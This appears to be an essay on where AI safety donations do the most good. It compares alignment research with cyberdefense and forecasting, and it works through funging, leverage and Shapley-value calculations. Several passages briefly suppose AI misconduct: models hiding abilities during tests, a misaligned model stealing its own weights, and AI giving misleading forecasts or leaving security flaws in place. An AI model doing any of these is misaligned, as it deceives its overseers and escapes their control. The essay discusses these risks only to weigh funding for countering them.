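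SFF's figures include other causes, though *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts 86% of that year's round in AI. Some money also appears twice, because Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, supplied $29 million of SFF's 2026 round. The investor Jaan Tallinn supplied the other $34 million.

Even if the estimates have large errors, safety philanthropy has probably about tripled in a year, so under the logarithmic model its next dollar is worth about a third of what it was in 2025. But the total is still less than 1% of what the world spends on information security, which seems to favor the objection.

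But that comparison sets donations to AI safety against all spending on cyberdefense. If a donor counts only donations, cyberdefense looks much more neglected than AI safety, because the Common Good Cyber Fund and the a16z partners' foundation are tiny compared with AI safety donors. A fair comparison also has to include what governments and companies spend on alignment.

Manifund gives no total for either, but it lists some programs. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has more than £27 million from backers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and charities. AI Forge, a program of DARPA and the US National Science Foundation, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's research on interpretability, control and similar subjects. NVIDIA has promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years.

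AI companies' safety teams could cost more than all of these. If the companies employ 1,000 safety researchers at $1 million each, including computing power, adding that $1 billion to the total would lower the estimated value of the next dollar by about a third. Some of the researchers would be making products more reliable for customers, just as some security spending protects retailers from fraud.

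### The case for more funders

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* argued that money was still scarce. It estimated that philanthropy for climate change, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety in 2024. If climate giving has not changed, it would be only five to eight times as large as Manifund's total for 2026.

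Coefficient Giving also said it could usually offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures chooses not to fund some good projects. Policy groups also benefit from varied donors. A conservative think tank is more persuasive if it has conservative funders, and a group working on European policy is more persuasive if it has European ones.

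Many groups want less than half of their money to come from any one source, so a new donor's dollar can let them accept about another dollar from Good Ventures. The benefit of this match depends on what Good Ventures would otherwise have funded. Suppose a dollar does one unit of good in Good Ventures' next-best grant and two units at a think tank. The donor's dollar and the matching dollar together do four units of good at the think tank, but the matching dollar would have done one unit in the next-best grant, so the net gain is three. If the think tank were no better than the next-best grant, the net gain would be one unit, the same as without a match.

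The objection is stronger for donors who can fund these opportunities, because a cyberdefense or forecasting grant would have to be a better use of their money. However, Coefficient Giving was recruiting donors when it made the estimate, and new funders have since begun to fund some of the neglected work. Astralis, for example, pools money from donors in several countries and funds policy work in Europe and Asia.

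### What 53 experts thought $10 million could do

*Expert Survey* (2025) is the best attempt to compare technical projects directly. Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked researchers about 105 areas of AI reliability and security. Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from one to five. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion of economic damage. The tractability statement was that spending about $10 million more over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

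The survey's tractability rating measures progress per extra dollar, so it already includes neglectedness, unlike tractability in the three-factor formula. O'Brien and colleagues scored each area's promise by multiplying its two average ratings, so a high score should roughly indicate a good use of the next $10 million.

The list covered only work on AI models and their immediate surroundings, so it left out general cyberdefense and judgmental forecasting. The table shows the closest areas, with two alignment methods for comparison. In debate, AI models criticize each other's reasoning while a person judges. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report the information it holds internally. The ranks are out of the 76 areas with enough ratings.

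| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 |
| Testing models' hacking ability | 5 | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Estimating cyber threats from advanced AI | 9 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Protecting model weights and encryption keys | 31 | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Debate | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
| Data center security | 34 | 4.14 | 3.43 | 7 |
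| Eliciting latent knowledge | 39 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Controlling access to models | 44 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |

These ratings give little support to the idea that alignment methods are clearly better than security work. Testing and monitoring were rated higher than both. The top-rated area involves forecasting, but researchers would do it by studying how performance changes with a model's size, which a grant to a platform like Metaculus would not pay for.

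The samples are too small to settle the ranking of the areas. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 people and got 53 responses, and each ranked area had between 3 and 16 ratings. If one of the three people who gave the top area a five for importance had given it a three, the area would have fallen to sixth. Respondents chose which subjects to rate, and many had published in them, so they may have favored their own work. The scores also don't measure how much better one area is than another, because a five for importance does not mean 25% more important than a four.

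The growth in funding has also made the survey's question less useful. Putting $10 million into each of the 105 areas would cost $1.05 billion, which is less than donors were expected to give in 2026. A donor now needs to know what a second or third $10 million would do in an area.

Security could be a better use of larger budgets. O'Brien and colleagues identified eight areas that respondents considered very important but hard to advance with $10 million. Most were in security engineering, such as controlling access and protecting the supply chain for hardware and software. They recommended coordinated programs costing more than $10 million over two to five years. If donors have already funded the best small projects in testing and monitoring, such programs could be the next best use of their money, though AI companies and governments might pay for some of them.

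### New money, promised and paid

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is the largest new source of money. At the end of 2025, it held $140 billion in OpenAI shares and $27 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It has committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its name for reducing the risks of AI. However, it did not say how quickly it would pay out the money, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*.

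The OpenAI Foundation's actual grants have been much smaller. Its first round gave $40.5 million to 208 community organizations, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. That is why Manifund counts nothing for AI safety in 2025. By December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report. These grants are separate from OpenAI's own $1 billion offer to defenders.

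Much of the foundation's money is for other causes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets alone. In June the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million for AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of those grants. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for 2026 is therefore much less certain than Coefficient Giving's $1 billion.

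Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, as Fortune reported in October 2026. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors gave away 10% of that each year, they would give $37 billion a year, and a 5% share for AI safety would double the 2026 total. But Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said the organization had "basically no idea" how much of the money it would receive. Donors should not yet count any of this as spending.

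New money could also fill the gaps in cyberdefense and forecasting. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation says it expects to concentrate on important organizations with less money, since large companies can pay for their own security. That is close to what the public-goods reply recommends. Forecasting is not among the foundation's four areas of AI resilience, but other new funders support it. The Transformative AI Fund, which opened in August 2026, covers forecasting, and donors using Lightcone Commons decided to give $275,000 to Manifold, despite that year's dispute over whether forecasting platforms achieve anything.

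### Whether people or money are scarcer

If alignment research has enough money but too few people, another grant there may mostly raise salaries or move researchers between safety groups. Suppose a dollar of additional alignment research does three times as much good as a dollar of additional repair work on shared code, and 80% of a repair grant pays for work that would not otherwise happen. The alignment grant then does more good only if more than about 27% of it pays for additional research.

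The evidence on whether other AI safety work is a better use of the money is mixed. Coefficient Giving says that promising projects outnumber the people available to work on them, and that its staff's time is the main limit on its impact. But it can move large sums quickly when it finds the right people. It committed $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organization, and took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to involve mathematicians in AI safety.

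Small projects still compete for scarce money. When grantmaking.ai, a new program housed under Manifund, gave away $1 million in 2026, reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications, but it had money for only 33 projects. A fund for research on corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to accept correction) chose eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Some of the rejected projects were surely weak, but a donor who can judge such projects may find good ones that larger funders have no time to investigate.

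More money can also increase the supply of research. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries and buy more computing power. As AI systems do more of the research, computing power should become a better substitute for people, so alignment research could use larger budgets. A shortage of researchers would then be a weaker reason to fund systemic work instead. Systemic work can also run short of people, as Chaver found for the security of advanced AI.

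### Who else would pay, and what if alignment fails?

AI companies have good reasons to make models follow ordinary instructions, since customers dislike models that don't, but less reason to look for abilities that a model hides during tests. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company may even want to understate a model's abilities to satisfy regulators. Hardly anyone has a commercial reason to buy independent tests for hidden abilities, so these tests are a strong competitor for a safety donor's money.

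Cyberdefense has more potential buyers, since a bank or hospital can see its own losses from an attack. Coefficient Giving once supported Theorem, then a research nonprofit that developed ways to prove AI-written code correct. Theorem is now a start-up with private investors, which may be a success for the original grant but also suggests another grant for such tools would add less. Cybench, a test of models' hacking skills that Coefficient Giving also supported, is more like alignment research because everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid. Governments and companies use it to test models before release.

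Systemic work might also limit the harm if alignment fails. Good security might stop a misaligned model from stealing its own weights or breaking into power grids, and a good forecast might lead a company to delay a dangerous model. Security also protects against people who misuse a well-behaved model, a danger that alignment research may not reduce.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that developers build a powerful misaligned AI. If they do, the chance of catastrophe is 50%, and if they don't, it is 5%, because of human misuse. The table compares three programs with the same cost. One reduces the chance of misalignment by a tenth, and the other two each reduce by a tenth the chance that a given danger leads to catastrophe.

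| Program | Chance of catastrophe | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | – |
| Alignment research | 13.1% | 0.9 points |
| Security that works against people and misaligned AI | 12.6% | 1.4 points |
| Security that works only against people | 13.6% | 0.4 points |

The numbers are invented, but the ranking depends heavily on whether security would hold against a misaligned AI. A very capable one might find flaws faster than anyone could repair them. Defenders and forecasters also increasingly rely on AI, and a misaligned model could leave flaws in place or give misleading forecasts, so alignment research would protect their work too.

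### Whether one donor needs a portfolio

These uncertainties are a good reason for safety philanthropy as a whole to fund several kinds of work. Nobody knows whether alignment will succeed, and returns diminish in each area as its budget grows. A funder with $1 billion a year would eventually do better by moving some money from the most promising area to the next one.

A donor with $100,000 does not face the same problem, because a gift that size barely changes the value of the next dollar in a field that spends hundreds of millions. Splitting the gift between the best area and the second best would therefore usually do less good than giving it all to the best. Other donors already fund a variety of areas. A person saving for retirement spreads investments because one bad loss could ruin them, but a donor who wants to reduce the total risk from AI has no such reason to make sure that some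 of their own grants succeed.

Small donors still need to know what other donors are funding. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the expected total for 2026, so its choices largely determine how the field divides its money. If it gives too little to security for AI companies' computers, a small donor could reasonably give everything to that work. But if many small donors noticed the same gap and acted separately, they could together give too much.

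A somewhat larger donor in a very small field may need to diversify. If employers spend $20 million a year on the main security problems for advanced AI, as in the earlier example, another $5 million would raise spending by a quarter and, under the logarithmic model, lower the value of the next dollar by 20%. A donor whose second choice was more than 80% as good at the start should therefore switch to it before spending the whole $5 million.

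## Estimating what one grant adds

A donor considering a particular grant can ask directly what the money would change, and the size of the field is only a rough guide to the answer. Several critics think effective altruists have relied too heavily on neglectedness. GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends health and poverty charities, has developed a more direct method of estimating what a grant adds.

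### Problems with neglectedness as a test

Some effective altruists argue that donors should ask whether a particular solution is neglected rather than whether the whole problem is. For example, people spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, but only a small fraction of that on ways to grow food if smoke from a war blocks the sun. Similarly, companies pay far more to find flaws in open-source software than to repair them. But other funders may have good reasons for not funding a solution, as some people argued about nuclear risk.

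*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that if all donors had the same values and information, a small budget would not indicate a good opportunity, and the causes that received nothing would be the worst ones to fund. Real donors disagree more than this, so the essay recommends looking for causes that others neglect for reasons unrelated to impact, such as different values. By that test, a refusal from another AI safety funder is a worse sign than a refusal from a bank that would gain little from a repair.

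*Against neglectedness* criticizes the three-factor formula. Anyone who could fill in all three factors would already know the good done per dollar, so the formula adds no information. It also can't be applied to a cause that has no money yet, because any grant would be an infinite percentage increase. And it adds together money spent on opposing efforts, so campaigns for and against nuclear power both count toward the total for climate change, though they partly cancel out. The essay concludes that even a brief look at the facts of a cause is better evidence than its neglectedness.

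The essay also describes problems where nearly all the benefit comes at the end, such as developing a vaccine, which helps nobody until it works. Fixing a software flaw is partly like this, because a patch protects nobody until people install it. So a grant to help people install patches could be worth a lot even after others have spent heavily on the earlier steps.

Returns can also rise before they fall. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius (2020) first saw the lack of people working on the welfare of fish used as bait as an advantage, but later saw a disadvantage too. A new cause has no experts to learn from, no organization to fund, and few people who care about it. If overcoming these obstacles costs $400,000, a $100,000 grant may achieve nothing by itself, while a $1 million grant pays for $600,000 of useful work. saulius considered this only a minor argument against new causes,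 because trying one also shows how promising it is.

Feng adds that later spending can make earlier spending more valuable, as when more people adopt a standard or builders learn from experience. Feng's main example is solar power, which dominated the record $386 billion invested in renewable energy in the first half of 2025 but still supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. More investment lowers costs and encourages people to build storage and charging stations. However, investors will build a lot of solar power without donations, so rising returns alone don't show that a donor would add much.

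In cyberdefense, set-up costs can be a reason to fund the more crowded areas. A donor can pay maintainers through Alpha-Omega, which already exists, but may have to start an organization to work on the most neglected problems in Chaver's survey.

### How GiveWell accounts for other funders

GiveWell adjusts its estimates for "leverage", its word for crowding in, and for funging. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) explains leverage with an imaginary charity that buys $5,000 of magic pills:

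1. The purchase leads the government to spend $5,000 on distributing the pills, which save 1,000 lives.
2. The government would otherwise have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives.
3. The charity has therefore added 750 lives for $5,000, or about $6.67 per life.

In 2011 GiveWell would have divided the full $10,000 by 1,000 lives and got $10 per life. From 2014 to 2016 it would have counted the government's money at half its value, because that money would otherwise have done half as much good, and got $7.50. The current method makes charities that attract money from other funders look better, as long as that money would otherwise have done less good.

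To account for funging, GiveWell estimates the chance that someone else would pay for a program if GiveWell didn't, and the value of what they would otherwise do with that money. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) applies this to a program that gives children medicine to prevent malaria. GiveWell estimates the chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay for the program at 20% in Sokoto, a state in Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. It thinks the freed money would do about 14% as much good as the program.

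If 100 is the program's value before the adjustment, then

Sokoto: 100 − 0.20 × 100 + 0.20 × 14 ≈ 83

Togo: 100 − 0.65 × 100 + 0.65 × 14 ≈ 44

So funging alone makes a grant in Sokoto nearly twice as valuable as one in Togo. GiveWell's final estimates differ even more, with the Sokoto grant at about 30 times the value of giving people cash and the Togo grant at about 11 times, so other differences between the two places must matter too.

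GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* lists leverage and funging separately. Leverage lowers the estimate by only 0.3%, while funging lowers it by 43% in Burkina Faso. GiveWell's middle range for that funging reduction is 23% to 64%.

These adjustments are much smaller than the thousandfold penalty that the logarithmic model can give a large field. GiveWell has already estimated how much good the program does, so it only has to adjust for who else would pay. The logarithmic model also includes a guess about how good the remaining projects are, whereas a donor considering a particular project can investigate how good it is. GiveWell's method leaves out some long-term effects, such as a government adopting a program after a charity has shown that it works. GiveWell considers those separately, without putting a number on them.

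### Adding the cost of delay

GiveWell's calculation treats the other funder's program as equally valuable, but a security repair can lose much of its value if it comes a year late. A donor can allow for this with a slightly longer formula:

value added = value now − chance of another funder × value if that funder pays later + chance of another funder × good done by the freed money

Suppose a project is worth 100 units if a donor funds it now and 70 if someone else funds it a year later. There is a 60% chance that another funder would pay next year, and that funder's freed money would do 20 units of good elsewhere. The grant adds

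100 − 0.6 × 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 70

If the other funder is 95% likely to pay and the delayed project would be worth 95, the grant adds much less:

100 − 0.95 × 95 + 0.95 × 20 ≈ 29

A grant can add value even when another funder would certainly have replaced it. If the other funder in the first case were sure to pay, the grant would still add 50 units: 30 from doing the project earlier and 20 from the freed money. When delay destroys most of a project's value, the freed money may do more good than the late project would have, in which case the grant adds more than the project is worth.

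### Two imagined grants

Suppose a donor has $500,000 and can fund either repairs to open-source code or conditional forecasts. The values and probabilities in both examples are assumed, and both use the same units.

The first grant pays two maintainers for a year to fix flaws that AI tools have found in a package. The repairs are worth 100 units if the maintainers start now. There is a 50% chance that a company coalition would otherwise pay for them next year, when they would be worth only 40 units because attackers would have exploited many of the flaws. If the coalition would have paid, the grant frees its money to do 20 units of good elsewhere. On average, the grant adds 100 − (0.5 × 40) + (0.5 × 20) = 90 units.

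The coalition's members would be more likely to pay for repairs to a package they rely on, and they would probably do it within weeks, so the repairs would lose less of their value.

| Assumed case | Chance that the coalition pays | Value of its later repairs | Value added by the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package few members use | 50% | 40 | 90 |
| Only the chance is higher | 95% | 40 | 81 |
| Only the delay is shorter | 50% | 90 | 65 |
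| Package many members use | 95% | 90 | 34 |

Changing the value of the later repairs affects the estimate more than changing the chance that the coalition pays, but changing both lowers it most. Vaintrob's *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to mistakes in rough estimates of this kind, recommends looking for views of the world that would push several numbers in the same direction. Changing only one number at a time would never bring the estimate below 65 here, and would hide how little a grant for a popular package might add.

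The second grant pays for forecasts of what would happen under each of several rules that a government agency is considering for AI companies. A better choice of rule is worth 500 units, and there is a 10% chance that the forecasts lead to one, so they are worth 50 on average. There is a 40% chance that the agency would otherwise buy similar forecasts next year. They would then be worth 40% as much, or 20 units, because officials would already have made some of the decisions. The agency's freed money would do 5 units of good. The grant adds

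50 − 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 44

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Lower and higher values | Value added by the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the forecasts improve the decision | 10% | 2% and 30% | 10 and 128 |
| Value of a better decision | 500 | 250 and 1,000 | 23 and 86 |
| Chance that the agency pays next year | 40% | 10% and 90% | 49 and 37 |
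| Share of the value left after a year | 40% | 10% and 90% | 50 and 34 |
| Good done by the freed money | 5 | 0 and 20 | 42 and 50 |

This result depends mostly on the chance that the forecasts improve the decision, and much less on whether the agency would have paid. A donor would therefore do better to find out which official will make the decision, when, and what could change that person's mind than to spend weeks studying the agency's budget.

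With these numbers, the repairs to the less popular package are the better grant unless the forecasts have at least a 21% chance of improving the decision. Compared with repairs to the popular package, the forecasts need only about an 8% chance. The comparison also assumes that the donor knows how much the repairs reduce severe harms from AI. If the repairs are worth half as much, both now and later, the first grant adds only 50 units.

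### When two funders claim the same result

Suppose one donor pays for repairs to hospital software and another pays engineers to install them. Together they produce 100 units of good, but if either had not paid, they would have produced none. Each donor therefore has a counterfactual impact of 100 units, and adding the two figures gives 200 units of good when there were only 100.

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, divide the credit among funders so that the shares add up to the true total. Each funder's share is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. In the hospital project, the first donor to join adds nothing and the second adds 100. Each donor comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets an average of 50.

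The opposite error can also happen. Sempere (2019) points out in *Shapley values* that Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so neither made a counterfactual difference. Under Shapley values, each gets half the credit.

Sempere argues that donors should choose grants by their Shapley value, because donors who each try to maximize their own counterfactual impact can do less good together. Suppose each of the two donors to the hospital project could instead have funded a separate project worth 60 units. If each assumes the other will fund the hospital, both will choose it too, because each counts all 100 units as their own impact. Together they produce 100 units instead of 120. The Shapley value credits each donor with only 50 units for the hospital, so donors who use it would choose the separate projects.

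One reply is that the donors have estimated their counterfactual impact badly. If the first donor stayed out, the second might fund a separate project worth 60, so the first donor would add only 40 by joining. A donor who predicted this would choose the separate project without needing Shapley values.

If the second donor has already paid and cannot get the money back, the first donor should join, because joining adds 100 units instead of 60. Comparing only the Shapley values of 50 and 60 would lead to the wrong choice. Critics of Shapley values make this point with an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Defenders answer that a correct calculation would treat the other donor's payment as fixed. They also say that few funders' plans are fixed, because large funders watch each other and adjust their giving every year.

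Work that someone else is almost certain to fund can also rank higher under Shapley values. Suppose a donor with $5,000 can save one life through a program nobody else will fund, or pay for a program that saves three lives but has a 99.9% chance of getting the money elsewhere. A simple Shapley calculation credits the donor with half of the three lives, or 1.5 lives, so the second program ranks higher. But funding it would save only about 0.003 additional lives, plus whatever good the other funder does with the money it didn't have to spend.

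The answer can also depend on how someone groups the participants. In one of Sempere's examples, a nonprofit spends $100,000 on vaccination reminders. Its cost per vaccination is $0.40 if the government counts as one participant and $2.20 if it counts as ten necessary agencies, though the same number of people get vaccinated.

Expected counterfactual impact is therefore the better measure for deciding on the next grant, provided the donor predicts how other funders will respond. Shapley values are more useful for dividing credit afterward, such as when a group of donors publishes a total or compares the records of organizations that worked together. Donors who can plan together need neither measure, because they can compare the total results of different plans.

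### Evidence about what others will pay for

A donor can replace some of the guesses in these calculations with evidence:

- **Refusals by other funders.** Applicants can tell a donor who turned them down and why. A funder that liked the project but had spent this year's budget may well pay next year. One that never funds maintainers probably won't.
- **The fate of rejected projects.** GiveWell examined mosquito-net distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation had considered but not funded, and found that other funders paid for some of them. A safety funder could check its own rejected applications in the same way.
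- **Agency budgets and responsibilities.** In Nigeria, each malaria funder supports particular states. GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium* judged that the Global Fund, one of the two large malaria funders, was unlikely to pay for the medicine in states outside its area. For forecasts, a donor could check whether the agency's draft budget includes any money for them.
- **Priorities when money is short.** GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps* considered grants after the United States cut its foreign aid in 2025. GiveWell guessed that governments would pay for malaria treatment before prevention, which made a grant for prevention less likely to replace their money.
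- **Company roadmaps.** A donor can ask a security firm when it plans to release a similar tool, or ask a coalition which packages it will adopt next. Plans slip, so the donor should also ask whether anyone has started the work.

People may not answer honestly. An agency that hopes for a grant has a reason to say it cannot pay, and a company may exaggerate how close its product is to release in order to discourage competitors. Signed contracts and approved budgets are better evidence than statements of interest.

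In 2024, GiveWell paid the Center for Global Development, a research organization, $197,000 to find out why other funders had not already paid for its top charities' programs. According to GiveWell's *Center for Global Development* (2024), the researchers planned to interview health ministries, aid agencies and large foundations. GiveWell worried that some would not speak frankly if their answers could become public.

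The study cost little compared with the grants it could improve. GiveWell has directed more than $120 million to one of those charities, New Incentives, which pays Nigerian families to have their babies vaccinated (GiveWell 2025). A donor with $500,000 cannot afford a study like this, but a few days of phone calls might be enough to find out whether a coalition already plans to adopt a package.

### How hope can bend an estimate

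People who make the neglectedness objection can answer that detailed estimates give a donor more opportunities to reach the conclusion they want. Suppose two grantmakers assess the project from the first calculation, which is worth 100 units if a donor funds it now, and only one of them likes the project.

| Assumption | Hopeful grantmaker | Skeptical grantmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that another funder pays | 40% | 80% |
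| Value if that funder pays later | 60 | 80 |
| Good done by the freed money | 30 | 10 |
| Value added by the grant | 88 | 44 |

None of these guesses is absurd, but one result is twice the other. Vaintrob calls this danger "conclusion-laundering", which means presenting an opinion as a calculation without adding any evidence.

Even GiveWell's researchers, who spend more than 50,000 hours a year on evidence and judgments, have to guess how likely another funder is to contribute. When a reader asked why they had put the chances at 20% and 65%, a GiveWell employee replied that the estimates were "necessarily subjective guesses".

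GiveWell has also made large errors about how well programs work. It granted about $65 million for chlorine dispensers to make drinking water safer, but later found that only about a third as many people were using them as it had estimated. It now thinks New Incentives is about twice as cost-effective as it first estimated. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), the researcher Alex Cohen called its pre-grant estimates "pretty noisy".

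These two errors went in opposite directions, so they are not evidence that hope biased the estimates. But even random errors produce overoptimism when a donor funds whichever of many projects has the highest estimate, because that project is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. Safety donors probably face larger errors than GiveWell, because they can rarely count the catastrophes they prevented, while GiveWell can at least count the people who use a dispenser.

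A crude comparison of budgets is harder to skew, since anyone can check how much a government or company has spent. But a donor's hopes can still affect how they define the field. Vaintrob gives the example of a program to vaccinate 100 people. An advocate redefines the problem to include another 100,000 people in a war zone whom nobody can reach, which makes it about 1,000 times as important. The advocate then assumes that tractability has fallen by at most a factor of 100, since it rarely varies by more. The program now looks ten times better, though the money would still vaccinate the same 100 people.

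The budget comparison is most useful for deciding how much evidence to demand. In a field where companies and governments spend billions, a donor could refuse to fund a project until its advocate names the most likely other funders and shows either why they won't pay or why waiting for them would do serious harm. This rule would exclude some good projects whose advocates can't get the evidence, but it would also keep the donor from relying only on a hopeful guess about other funders. The donor can also estimate each project's chance of finding other money before making or rejecting a grant, then check a year later who paid for the rejected projects. After a few dozen decisions, the donor could see whether projects given a 20% chance had found other money far more often than that.
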